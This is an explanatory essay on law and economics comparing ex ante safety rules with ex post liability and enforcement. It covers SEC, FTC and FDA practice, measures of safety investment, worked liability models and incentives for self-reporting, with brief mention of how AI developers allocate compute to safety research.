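# Ex Ante Rules, Ex Post Enforcement and How Much Firms Invest in Safety

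## The two approaches and how safety investment is measured

Safety regulation is law meant to make firms prevent harm to their customers, workers and the public. It broadly takes two forms. An ex ante ("before the event") rule is a duty that lawmakers or an agency define before the firm acts, and it applies whether or not anyone is harmed. Ex post ("after the event") enforcement is action by a regulator, prosecutor or private plaintiff after harm has occurred or someone suspects a violation. The parties often don't learn exactly what the duty was until the case ends.

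A speed limit is an ex ante rule. It is posted in advance, and a driver who exceeds it breaks the law even on an empty road. A lawsuit after a crash is ex post enforcement. The injured person claims that the driver was careless, and a judge or jury decides what a careful driver would have done on that road in that weather.

A rule can lead a firm to spend on safety by requiring precautions, and a lawsuit can do so by making harm expensive. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades over which works better. The choice also affects how readily firms disclose their problems and how hard they fight in court. Governments now face this choice again with the companies that train the most capable AI models.

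### Four questions behind the labels

The two labels combine several choices that lawmakers can make separately. One is when to specify what a duty requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, used this timing to distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers specify what a rule requires before people act, while the content of a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, is determined afterwards. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question. A speed limit is simple and fixed in advance, but a court may weigh a dozen factors in deciding whether a driver was careless, which makes the law on carelessness complicated without making it more predictable.

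Lawmakers must also decide what triggers intervention. The trigger can be an application, as when a drug maker needs approval before selling a new medicine, or it can be an inspection, a suspected violation or an actual harm. This decision is separate from when the content of a rule is set. For example, drivers know the speed limit beforehand, but police intervene only after a driver has broken it.

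A legislature, an agency, a court or sometimes the firm itself can write the standard. *The Timing and Source of Regulation*, a law article on financial markets, treats the timing of regulation and its legal source as separate variables, a distinction that is useful well beyond finance. For example, a court ruling from ten years ago began as ex post enforcement against one defendant, but it may guide a firm today as clearly as any published regulation.

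The remaining choice is the sanction, which ranges from a warning through fines and damages to prison. A firm that weighs costs responds to the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction. A precise rule with a trivial fine may therefore produce less spending on safety than a vague duty with ruinous damages. That difference would reflect the size of the sanctions and would not show that rules do not work.

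### Three American agencies

US agencies have surprisingly wide freedom to choose between the two approaches. The law review article *Regulation by Enforcement* describes both. In rulemaking, an agency drafts a rule, publishes the proposal, answers public comments, revises the text and issues a final version that courts can review. In adjudication, it brings a case against a particular firm over its past conduct. If the agency wins with a new reading of the law, other firms in the same position have to take that reading into account. Regulation by enforcement means making policy through such cases, under a general statute, instead of through published rules.

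Courts have mostly let agencies choose between rulemaking and enforcement, and the leading Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Chenery*, dates from 1947. Cases are often faster and cheaper than rulemaking, and sometimes an agency has no clear authority to write a rule. *Regulation by Enforcement* also lists less creditable motives, such as avoiding public comment and expanding the agency's territory. Critics mainly complain that enforcement without a prior rule is unfair, citing fair notice, the principle that a firm may not be punished for breaching a duty it could not have known about. Defenders of the agencies have called this complaint "bogus". The article takes neither side, but it notes that a court that rejects an agency's novel theory may also narrow the power the agency relied on.

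Three agencies recur in this debate, and they sit in different places on the four questions.

| | SEC, cryptocurrencies | FTC, data security | FDA, drug manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the duty get its content? | Largely in the case | In the case; in advance for a firm already under an order | Largely in advance |
| What triggers action? | A suspected violation | Often a data breach | Often an inspection |
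| Who writes the standard? | Congress in outline, courts and the SEC in detail | Congress in outline, the FTC and the firm in a settlement | The agency, in regulations |
| What is the sanction? | Fines, bars, orders to stop | An order, then penalties for breaking it | A public letter, then seizure, injunction, penalties or prosecution |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US investment markets, applied statutes from the 1930s to digital tokens. Those statutes cover any "investment contract", which the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946) as an investment of money in a common enterprise, with profits expected from the efforts of others. It is hard to say whether Bitcoin, which has no central promoter, fits that definition, and lower courts have adopted different tests of what makes an enterprise "common". In January 2025 the SEC (2025) stated that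 it had regulated crypto mainly by enforcement, "retroactively and reactively". This was a new acting chairman's verdict on earlier leadership, which is a reason to discount its tone. The SEC's approach was also not entirely retrospective, since its staff had published guidance and written to individual firms about how the *Howey* test applied to their tokens.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that is just as broad, banning "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits, as the FTC (2025) explains in a memo on its powers. For data security, the agency has read this as a reasonableness standard, which requires firms to take appropriate care but does not list the measures they must adopt. Nearly all the firms it accuses settle by signing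 a consent decree (formally, a consent order), which binds them to specific duties without an admission of liability.

Once a firm is under an FTC consent order, it faces ex ante rules. The order against the hotel company Marriott, for example, requires multi-factor authentication, encryption, an asset inventory, software patch management and an independent assessment every two years (*FTC's Consent Order Against Marriott*, 2025). A firm that breaks a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation. *From Reasonable to Particular*, a white paper from the IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals, traces a general move in FTC settlements towards such specific safeguards. Solove and Hartzog (2014) observe in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that other companies also look to the settlements for guidance, although hardly any court has ruled on them.

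The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to the ex ante model. It publishes manufacturing regulations and inspects drug factories against them, but it describes those regulations as deliberately flexible, leaving each manufacturer to decide how best to put the necessary controls in place. If an inspector finds serious violations, the FDA may send a warning letter, a public notice that the firm must correct them or risk formal action. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) calls the letter "informal and advisory", and the agency's position is that a firm cannot sue over it. One stated purpose of the letter is to make sure that top management understands how serious the problem is and commits the resources to fix it. According to FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*, the agency must verify that the firm has made the corrections before it closes the matter, usually by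 inspecting again.

So each agency mixes the two approaches, and the agencies differ from one another in almost every way. If drug makers turned out to spend more on quality than crypto exchanges spend on protecting customers, the reason might be detailed regulations, regular inspections, the power to seize products, or the fact that a contaminated medicine can kill people while a failed token costs them money. Agencies also tend to choose enforcement when markets move fast or when their authority to write rules is doubtful. They therefore use enforcement on many of the hardest problems, and a poor result may reflect the problem more than the method. Changes over time within one programme are better evidence, because the industry and the kind of harm stay roughly the same.

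### Five ways to measure safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff or time that a firm uses, or the revenue it gives up, to make harm less likely or less severe. Firms rarely publish these figures, so researchers use five kinds of evidence instead.

Spending is the most direct measure, but it depends on what the firm counts as safety. AI companies illustrate the difficulty. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable models and research into safety. In the model, extra safety work visibly reduces services to customers or slows progress. An outsider would struggle to check this division. Cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or serves users, but safety research and capability research look much alike, and legitimate safety work can make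 a model more capable. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure covers everything else the company does, so the safety share remains unknown. Pledges can also mislead. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years, but a fixed amount like this becomes a smaller share of a company's computing power as the total grows.

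Staff numbers have a similar weakness. If a firm under investigation hires twenty people into "compliance" and fifteen of them are lawyers preparing its defence, its headcount rises but its product may be no safer.

Adopted controls are a more concrete measure, because an outsider can check whether a company encrypts its data or requires a second proof of identity at login. But companies may produce paperwork instead of improving safety. BakerHostetler's *We Talkin About Security or Are We* recounts the FTC's case against Verkada, a security-camera company. The agency alleged that an outside assessor had identified gaps in Verkada's security and that the company had failed to close them. A researcher who counted assessments would have scored Verkada as investing in safety. This is an allegation about one company and doesn't show how common the pattern is.

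Inspection results have the advantage of coming from someone other than the firm, but inspectors see few sites. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016. These covered less than one percent of the 8 million workplaces under the rules, according to Johnson (2017), a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*. The inspected sites are also not a random sample, because complaints and accidents prompt many of the visits. The appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* describes how this can bias estimates of the effect of publicizing violations. Publicity may change which workplaces get inspected as well as how they behave. If workers read about a neighbouring plant and start to complain about their own, inspectors will visit more of the bad sites, and the average number of violations per inspection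 can rise while workplaces in general are becoming safer.

The remaining measure is outcomes, such as injuries or data breaches. The public cares about these most directly, and they show when spending and paperwork rise without a fall in accidents. They are also noisy. A factory that has an unusually bad year attracts inspectors, and its injury rate then often returns to normal without their help. Scholz and Gray, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, found that injury rates at manufacturing plants tended to correct themselves in this way over a few years. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* (1993) tested for two further problems, that injuries cause inspections and that some plants are permanently more dangerous than others. It addressed them by studying the percentage change in each plant's injuries instead of the level. Even careful studies disagree, and *The Effect of Workplace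 Inspections on Worker Safety* attributes the wide range of findings partly to definitions. Studies differ in whether they count any inspection as the treatment or only one that ends in a penalty, and in whether they count all injuries or only particular types.

Data breaches are even harder to use as a measure of safety investment. A company that buys better monitoring will discover intrusions it used to miss, so its record can look worse at first even though it has invested more.

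### How much is enough, and whose behaviour changes

A regulator cannot tell from any of these measures whether a firm spends the right amount on safety. Economists usually define that amount as the point where a further dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Suppose a firm could take three precautions that cost $1 million each and would prevent expected harm of $5 million, $1.5 million and $300,000 respectively. It should take only the first two. A rule that required all three would raise safety investment from $2 million to $3 million, at a net loss of $700,000.

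Ex post enforcement can also make firms too cautious, in a way that spending figures don't show. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that court errors make liability unpredictable, and that firms may respond by staying out of a useful business. A firm that stays out causes no accidents and spends nothing on safety, but it also makes no product. Firms can still spend too little under either approach. In Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulators know too little about the risks to set the right requirement, while firms discount lawsuits that may never come or that they could not pay for in full. Asking which approach leads to more safety investment is therefore fair only where there is reason to think that firms start out investing too little.

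The measured effect of enforcement also depends heavily on which firms a study observes. Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the firm that receives it, and general deterrence is its effect on other firms. Scholz and Gray measured specific deterrence using actual inspections at a plant and general deterrence using the number expected at plants of that kind, and found that both affected accidents. *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (1993), which followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985, found that an inspection with a penalty cut injuries at that plant by 22 percent over the next few years. In the working-paper version, the estimated effect of all OSHA enforcement on injuries across the sample was about 2 percent.

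General deterrence is much harder to detect. Wayne Gray told Safety+Health, in *OSHA enforcement*, that it is hard to observe how a firm reacts to a penalty it may never face. Johnson measured this effect using OSHA's press releases, which the agency issued when penalties at a site passed a fixed cutoff. Sites just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be alike, so a difference between the neighbours of the two groups can be attributed to the publicity. Johnson (2020), in the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance at other workplaces as much as one press release did.

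Such an effect complicates the simplest research design, which compares firms that a regulator has punished with firms that it has not. If the unpunished firms also improved after reading about the sanction, the two groups will differ little, and a sanction that worked across a whole industry will appear to have had almost no effect.

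## Economic theory: when each approach makes a firm spend more on safety

Economic models of safety usually start with a firm that can make an accident less likely by spending money. Let x be its safety spending, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and H the harm an accident would cause. Society bears the cost of the precautions as well as the harm, so the best level of spending is the one that minimises

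x + p(x)H.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows how, in principle, lawsuits alone can lead a firm to this level under either of the two main liability rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. Its own costs are then the same as society's, x + p(x)H, so it makes the choice that is best for society. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If courts set the standard at the ideal level and firms know it, a firm will meet it exactly, because spending less would expose it to the whole cost of an accident and spending more would gain it nothing.

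Strict liability requires a court to measure only the harm, while negligence also requires it to work out how much care was ideal and how much the firm took. Firms also do too much of the risky activity under negligence, because a careful firm does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

Both results assume that victims always sue successfully and that firms can always pay. Now let q be the chance that a firm has to pay after causing an accident, and let A be its assets. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so under strict liability it minimises

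x + q × p(x) × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

A firm therefore spends too little on safety if q is below 1 or A is below H. At the best level for society, the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so −p′(x) × H = 1, where p′(x) is the change in accident probability from one more dollar. The firm stops where −p′(x) × q × min(H, A) = 1. Since q × min(H, A) is smaller than H, one more dollar reduces the accident probability by more at the firm's stopping point than at society's best level. Precautions have diminishing returns, so the firm must be spending less than is best for society.

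### A worked example

Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of harm and the firm can spend nothing, $5 million or $20 million on safety. All costs in the table are expected costs and include the safety spending.

| | Spend $0 | Spend $5m | Spend $20m | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an accident | 10% | 5% | 2% | |
| Cost to society | $100m | $55m | $40m | $20m |
| Cost to a firm with ample assets, q = 30% | $30m | $20m | $26m | $5m |
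| Cost to a firm with $200m of assets, q = 100% | $20m | $15m | $24m | $5m |
| Cost to a firm with $200m of assets, q = 30% | $6m | $8m | $21.2m | $0 |

The firm's choice depends on q × min(H, A), the amount it can expect to pay if an accident happens. The first $5 million of safety spending cuts the probability of an accident by five percentage points, so it saves the firm money only if that amount exceeds $100 million. The next $15 million cuts the probability by another three points, so it saves money only if the amount exceeds $500 million. The amounts for the three firms in the table are $300 million, $200 million and $60 million, so the first two spend only $5 million and the third spends nothing.

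If a low q is the only problem, courts can in theory solve it by raising damages. A firm that pays in 30 percent of cases would face the right expected penalty if it owed $3.33 billion each time, which is the harm divided by q. But higher damages give no extra incentive to a firm with $200 million, which loses everything whether it owes $1 billion or $10 billion. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Even a large company can be judgment-proof if the harm is big enough relative to its assets. Schwartzstein and Shleifer doubt that judgment-proof firms explain much actual regulation, since regulators often deal with large corporations that have considerable resources and access to insurance.

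A rule avoids both problems because a regulator can fine a firm for a missing precaution before anyone is hurt, and can set a fine the firm can afford. Suppose the regulator requires $20 million of spending, has a 50 percent chance of inspecting, and fines violators $50 million. Ignoring the rule costs $25 million on average and obeying it costs $20 million, so even a firm with no fear of lawsuits obeys. If the chance of inspection drops to 30 percent, the expected fine falls to $15 million and the same firm spends nothing. Spending only part of the $20 million wouldn't help, since the firm would still be in breach.

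The regulator also has to require the right amount of spending. If it mistakenly requires only $5 million, with the original 50 percent chance of inspection, the firm spends $5 million and no more. Full liability would correct the mistake, because a firm that must pay for all the harm prefers a total cost of $40 million to one of $55 million. Liability with q at 30 percent would not correct it.

Weak liability and a weakly enforced rule can together make a firm comply when neither would alone. The firm with ample assets and q of 30 percent spends $5 million under liability alone and nothing under the $20 million rule alone, with a 30 percent chance of inspection. Under both, its expected cost is $45 million if it spends nothing, $35 million if it spends $5 million and $26 million if it complies, so it complies. If the firm has only $200 million of assets, it still spends nothing, because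 that costs it about $21 million and complying costs $21.2 million.

### Which risks suit which approach

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that should decide between liability and regulation. Two of them are whether firms could pay for the harm they do (A) and whether they would be sued at all (q). Doubt about either strengthens the case for regulation.

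The third is who knows more about the risk. A manufacturer often understands its own product better than an official does, and liability lets it use that knowledge. But the official can also know more than the firm. Logue's *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* gives the example of a couple who run a small roadside hotel. They may be good at their business and still not know how much danger they create by going without automatic sprinklers, while the local fire authority knows that danger well.

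The fourth is administrative cost. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, sought to explain why governments so often use both approaches at once, when economists had mostly treated them as alternatives. They illustrate the usual view with two extremes. Letting people sue a neighbour who carelessly fells a tree is cheaper than writing permits for every kind of tree-felling, while air pollution harms so many people that regulations cost less than all their lawsuits.

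Shavell concluded that actual practice broadly fits these four factors. Lawmakers mostly leave ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. This rough fit can't show that they have struck the right balance in any particular industry.

The four factors also give a reason to combine the approaches, which Shavell set out in the formal model mentioned earlier. As Kolstad and colleagues explain, the regulator can't tell which firms would cause large accidents and which small ones, so it sets one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Adding liability gives the dangerous firms a reason to go beyond the rule, while the rule sets a minimum for firms that discount the threat of a lawsuit. The argument depends on liability having some weakness, because liability alone would be enough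 if q were 1 and every firm could pay. Differences in wealth seem to matter most. *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?* describes a model published by Schmitz in 2000, in which courts can award punitive damages to make up for the cases that victims never bring. Even then, using both approaches is best in the model if enough firms have little money.

### Galle and Logue on timing

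*In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015), by the law professor Brian Galle, argues that scholars had overstated the advantages of ex post penalties. Logue, one of the scholars Galle criticised, published a reply. Both prefer to put a price on harm and let firms decide how to reduce it. They disagree mainly about when the government should collect the money.

Logue accepts that collecting in advance has a clear advantage if firms are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay all the damages they would owe. In Logue's example, each unit of a product has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100 per unit. A company with $2 million of assets expects to pay only $20 per unit in liability, but it can afford a tax of $100 per unit and would then face the full cost.

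Galle's next two arguments, as Logue reports them, are that executives may expect to leave before a penalty arrives and that companies may lobby to cancel it before it falls due. Either possibility lowers the value of q that matters to the person making the decision. Logue calls the first a serious limitation. His answer to the second is a permanent compensation scheme like the ones for injured workers. Such a scheme pays victims automatically, without a new vote by lawmakers, and creates a group of people with an interest in defending it.

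They differ more over accuracy. After an accident, a court can measure the harm, while a regulator who sets a tax beforehand has to predict it. A regulator who knows only the industry average will overcharge the safest firms and undercharge the most dangerous ones, which gives the safest firms a reason to spend less on safety. Galle proposes sorting firms into a few risk groups and charging each group a different price. In his simulation, three prices caused only a quarter of the economic loss that a single price did. Logue replies that sorting could make matters worse if dangerous firms can easily pass themselves off as safe. He also points out that a court that measures harm precisely learns both how much to charge the firm and how much to compensate the victim.

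Logue's main proposal is compulsory liability insurance, which turns a possible future penalty into a premium due now. In the worked example, an insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion and could see the firm's safety spending would need to charge at least $100 million, $50 million or $20 million, depending on which of the three levels the firm chose. Even a firm with only $200 million of assets would then choose to spend $20 million on safety.

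But insurance fixes only the shortage of assets. If victims recover their losses in 30 percent of cases, the three premiums fall to $30 million, $15 million and $6 million, and the firm goes back to spending $5 million. Logue acknowledges other limits. Some states restrict the prices insurers can charge, and an insurer that invests in reducing risk may end up helping its competitors. Compulsory cover also means that a firm can't operate if no insurer will accept it.

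### When firms don't know the standard

The analysis so far assumes that the firm knows what the law requires. Under a reasonableness standard, it may have only a rough idea until a court decides its case. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care or too much.

Let R(x) be the firm's estimate of the chance that a court would judge spending of x to be inadequate. Under negligence, with q equal to 1 and ample assets, the firm minimises x + R(x)p(x)H. An extra dollar of care reduces the expected harm, which benefits the firm only if the court would have held it liable. It also makes a court less likely to find the firm liable, which could save it the full damages.

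At society's ideal level of spending, x\*, the balance comes down to a comparison between

1 − R(x\*) and r(x\*) × p(x\*)H,

where r is the amount by which one more dollar of care reduces R. The first term is the chance that a court would excuse the firm anyway, and the second is the value of the improvement in its chances. If the first is larger, the firm spends too little, and if the second is larger, it spends too much.

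The example firm could spend too much or too little on safety. Suppose it has a fourth option, spending $30 million, which lowers the accident probability only from 2 to 1.8 percent. The extra $10 million is wasteful because it prevents just $2 million of expected harm. But if the firm sees a 60 percent chance that a court would call $20 million careless and is sure that $30 million would satisfy any court, spending $20 million would cost it $32 million on average, including $12 million in expected damages. It therefore spends $30 million.

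Suppose instead that courts are erratic. Whatever the firm spent, there is a 60 percent chance that the court will excuse it and a 30 percent chance that the court will blame it. There is a 10 percent chance that the court will apply the ideal standard of $20 million. Spending $5 million on safety costs the firm $25 million on average, and spending $20 million costs it $26 million, so it spends $5 million.

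Overspending arises because a firm that falls just short of the standard pays for the entire accident. Calfee and Craswell find that if courts charged only for the additional harm the shortfall caused, uncertain firms would never spend too much, though they could still spend too little. Penalties are commonly recommended to equal the harm divided by the chance of punishment. This formula is right if courts charge only for the additional harm. If they charge for all of it, the correct multiplier is lower and can even be less than one. Raising damages would only give the firm that already spends a wasteful $30 million more reason to overspend. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) compares several ways of setting penalties and also finds that the standard formula often gives the wrong answer.

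These models assume that a firm cares only about its average cost. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo give managers a personal stake, because bankruptcy would damage their reputation and force them to look for another job. In their model, managers who dislike risk spend more than the ideal amount on safety, even if liability exactly equals the harm. Managers who dislike not knowing the odds also overspend. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo therefore suggest clearer laws or lower penalties to reduce this overspending. Theory alone can't establish whether a vague standard raises or lowers safety investment, because the effect depends on how vague the standard is, which way courts lean and how cautious managers are.

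### Why a rule might ask for less than the ideal

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson asked what a safety rule could add to negligence liability when the standard is uncertain. They assumed that no firm goes bankrupt and that victims always sue, which removes the usual reasons for regulation. In their 1987 working paper, they proved that firms spend too little on safety if uncertainty about the standard is large enough, and too much if it is small enough. Their example of large uncertainty is genetic engineering, which was then a new technology, and their example of small uncertainty is car accidents.

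A rule then works by changing what firms expect from the courts. It sets a minimum, and firms assume that no court will accept less. The firm that faced erratic courts spent $5 million. If a regulator now requires that amount, the firm can rule out the 60 percent chance of a court that would excuse anything. The other two possibilities keep their relative weights, so the firm faces a 75 percent chance of a court that always blames it and a 25 percent chance of one that applies the ideal standard. Spending $5 million would now cost the firm $55 million on average, while spending $20 million would cost $35 million, so the firm spends $20 million even though the rule requires only $5 million.

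Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when a safety rule is combined with negligence liability, the rule should generally require less than the ideal level of care. Liability already leads firms to take more care than the minimum, so a minimum set at the ideal level would lead them to exceed it. The exception is harms that never lead to a successful lawsuit, where liability adds no incentive and the rule should require the ideal level. If liability already makes firms spend too much, any rule that raises their spending makes things worse.

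The result depends heavily on how firms interpret the rule. In the example, the firm raised its estimate of the chance of facing a hostile court from 30 to 75 percent only because a regulator had published a low minimum. Had it taken the rule to mean that $5 million would satisfy most courts, it would have spent $5 million. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on this assumption about interpretation. They defend it by noting that courts do not treat compliance with a regulation as a complete defence against a negligence claim. They also assume that the regulator enforces the rule with certainty, which excludes cases like the firm in the worked example that ignored a rule because inspections were too rare.

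D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, reach a similar recommendation without relying on uncertainty. They study accidents that victims can partly avoid and for which money can't fully compensate them, such as fatal ones. In their model, a safety rule can let courts apply a higher, more efficient negligence standard, and the best rule is again lower than that standard.

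### When liability discourages useful products

Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should sometimes be a complete defence because courts make errors. In their model, some firms have safe designs, for which extra precautions achieve nothing, and others have unsafe designs that need them. Courts can see which precautions a firm took but sometimes mistake a safe design for an unsafe one.

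Suppose a safe power plant has a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion accident however much its owner spends on safety, and a court would wrongly call the design unsafe in 40 percent of cases. The owner's expected liability is $8 million. If the plant would earn the owner only $6 million, the owner won't build it, even if it is worth $50 million to the public and its expected harm is $20 million. A regulator could prevent this loss by examining the design in advance and limiting the liability of plants that it finds safe.

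Schwartzstein and Shleifer would abolish liability for approved firms if regulators never approve an unsafe design by mistake, or if the activity is so valuable that even unsafe firms do more good than harm. Otherwise they would keep liability but reduce the damages. Their case for regulation requires the public to gain more from the product than the firm does, and assumes that the government can't simply subsidise the firm. Their best policy can also lower safety spending, because an unsafe firm approved by mistake has less reason to take precautions.

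In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) consider products whose safety is unknown at first. A firm pays for tests before launch, and more evidence arrives once the product is in use. The government can make the firm pay while a bad product is on the market, order it to withdraw the product, or require approval before launch. If the firm captures all the benefits of a good product, making it pay for the full harm of a bad one leads it to test, launch and withdraw at the right times.

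Many products, such as vaccines, also benefit people who don't use them. Henry and colleagues show that for such products, a liability penalty just large enough to make the firm withdraw a bad product at the right time also weakens its incentive to gather evidence before launch. The firm gives up too early on products that look doubtful and launches promising ones on too little evidence.

The best combination depends on the size of the benefits to others. If they are small, the government should set approval and withdrawal standards at the ideal level and use liability to discourage excessive testing. Without liability, a firm profits from a launch but doesn't bear the harm, so it keeps testing products it should abandon. If the benefits are large, the government should drop liability and approve products on somewhat weaker evidence. Henry and colleagues see this pattern in practice, though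 they don't test it statistically. Liability is important for ordinary consumer products and aircraft but rare for medicines, which must pass clinical trials. In their model, firms can spend money to learn whether a product is safe but not to make it safer.

### Who looks for the harm

A firm can't prevent a harm until someone discovers it, and good enforcement can give the firm less reason to look for it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. More investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. After launch, a regulator can also investigate, fine the firm if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof.

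Figueroa and colleagues first find the fines, powers and budget that would lead the regulator to act efficiently after launch, then show that a firm facing such a regulator would not investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. The firm could avoid the ban by investigating, but the fine would then take all its profit.

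To get firms to investigate, lawmakers have to accept some inefficient decisions by the regulator. They could cap fines on the most dangerous products, so that a firm keeps some profit if it reveals the harm. Or they could let the regulator ban products without proof when their expected harm is small, so that the firm needs evidence to stay on the market. When several firms race for a market, each investigates less than a monopolist would, but together they may discover more, especially if luck largely decides who wins.

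The model applies to products that firms can't easily modify after launch, such as asbestos or lead paint. A firm that could redesign its product would have another reason to look for problems early. The regulator in the model also can't demand tests before launch, a power that an ex ante rule could provide. In the model, whatever the firm discovers becomes public automatically, so it never has to decide whether to report bad news.

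## Economic theory: what each approach does to disclosure and litigation

A firm that discovers a violation in its own operations can report it, or it can keep quiet, as Uber did about a 2016 data breach, and hope that nobody notices. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this choice to the standard model of law enforcement, in which regulators catch only some violators. Let f be the fine after a report, F the fine if the regulator finds a violation that the firm hid, and d the chance that it does. A firm that cares only about its average cost reports if

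f < d × F.

Suppose a firm is fined $10 million if it reports a violation and $50 million if it hides the violation and the regulator finds it. If the chance of being found is 15 percent, hiding costs $7.5 million on average, so the firm hides the violation. At 25 percent, hiding costs $12.5 million on average, so the firm reports it. The two options cost the same at 20 percent.

Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages in self-reporting. The regulator saves the cost of searching for violations that firms report, and firms face a certain fine instead of an uncertain one. The regulator can gain both with little loss of deterrence. With a 15 percent chance of detection, it could cut the fine after a report to just under $7.5 million, and firms would still expect to pay almost as much for breaking the law as before. A full amnesty would also bring in reports, but firms would then pay nothing for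 the violation.

Private lawsuits make reporting less attractive, because a report can alert victims as well as the regulator. If lawsuits cost the firm $5 million whenever the violation becomes known, reporting costs $15 million and discovery costs $55 million. With a 25 percent chance of discovery, hiding the violation costs an expected $13.75 million, so a firm that would have reported without the lawsuits now stays quiet.

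### When a firm's own tests become evidence

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the firm already knows about its violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, study firms that must first look for their violations. Their example is the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its Colorado brewery at considerable cost and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Colorado's health department then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review.

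An investigation leaves behind documents and employees who know what it found, which make the regulator more likely to discover the problem. Suppose a leak causes $10 million of harm and would cost $6 million to repair. The regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding it if the firm has investigated and a 15 percent chance otherwise. If the fine is $33.3 million, a firm that has investigated and knows about the leak expects to pay $10 million if it leaves the leak unrepaired, so it repairs it. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $5 million, which is less than the repair would cost, so it is better off not investigating even if investigating is free.

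Some leaks aren't worth repairing. If the repair cost $12 million, the only effect of an investigation would be to raise the firm's expected fine from $5 million to $10 million. A negligence rule solves this part of the problem, because the firm owes nothing for a leak it was reasonable to leave alone. It doesn't help with the $6 million repair, so firms investigate too little under negligence as well as under strict liability.

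The ideal solution is to fine a firm $33.3 million if it investigated and $66.7 million if it didn't. Either way, the firm expects to pay $10 million. Regulators can rarely tell how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes:

- **Disclosure.** The regulator charges $10 million for a leak that the firm reports and $66.7 million for one that it finds itself. A firm that knows about the leak would expect to pay $20 million for hiding it, so it either repairs or reports it. Firms might still report minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones.
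- **How the regulator found out.** In the article's example, revealing documents expose 70 percent of the investigating firms that get caught and 20 percent of the others. A fine of one and a third times the harm when there is such a document, and eight times the harm when there isn't, makes both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article prints the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums don't work at that figure.)
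- **What the firm would have done.** The regulator adds a penalty for any harm that the firm would have repaired had it known. This punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes a firm more if it knew about the harm and did nothing.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a version of the first. Its 1995 Audit Policy cancelled the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if a firm found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Firms that found it in some other way got a 75 percent reduction. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm. Stafford notes in *EPA's Audit Policy and Hazardous Waste Compliance* that regulators could also decide not to recommend criminal prosecution. Industry wanted more protection, and 21 states had by 2000 created an audit privilege,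 which keeps a firm's audit findings out of evidence.

Leniency lowers the fine when a firm reports a violation, so the regulator learns about it. A complete privilege would instead keep the chance of detection at 15 percent after an investigation. The firm would lose nothing by investigating, but the regulator and the victims might never learn what it found. A safe harbour protects a firm that has taken steps specified in advance, so it encourages testing only if testing is one of those steps.

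### Investigations without a written report

US companies that suffer a data breach often involve lawyers in the investigation to keep it confidential, because courts may protect what a consultant tells a lawyer who is advising a client. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about the effects of this practice. None of the 23 breach lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to.

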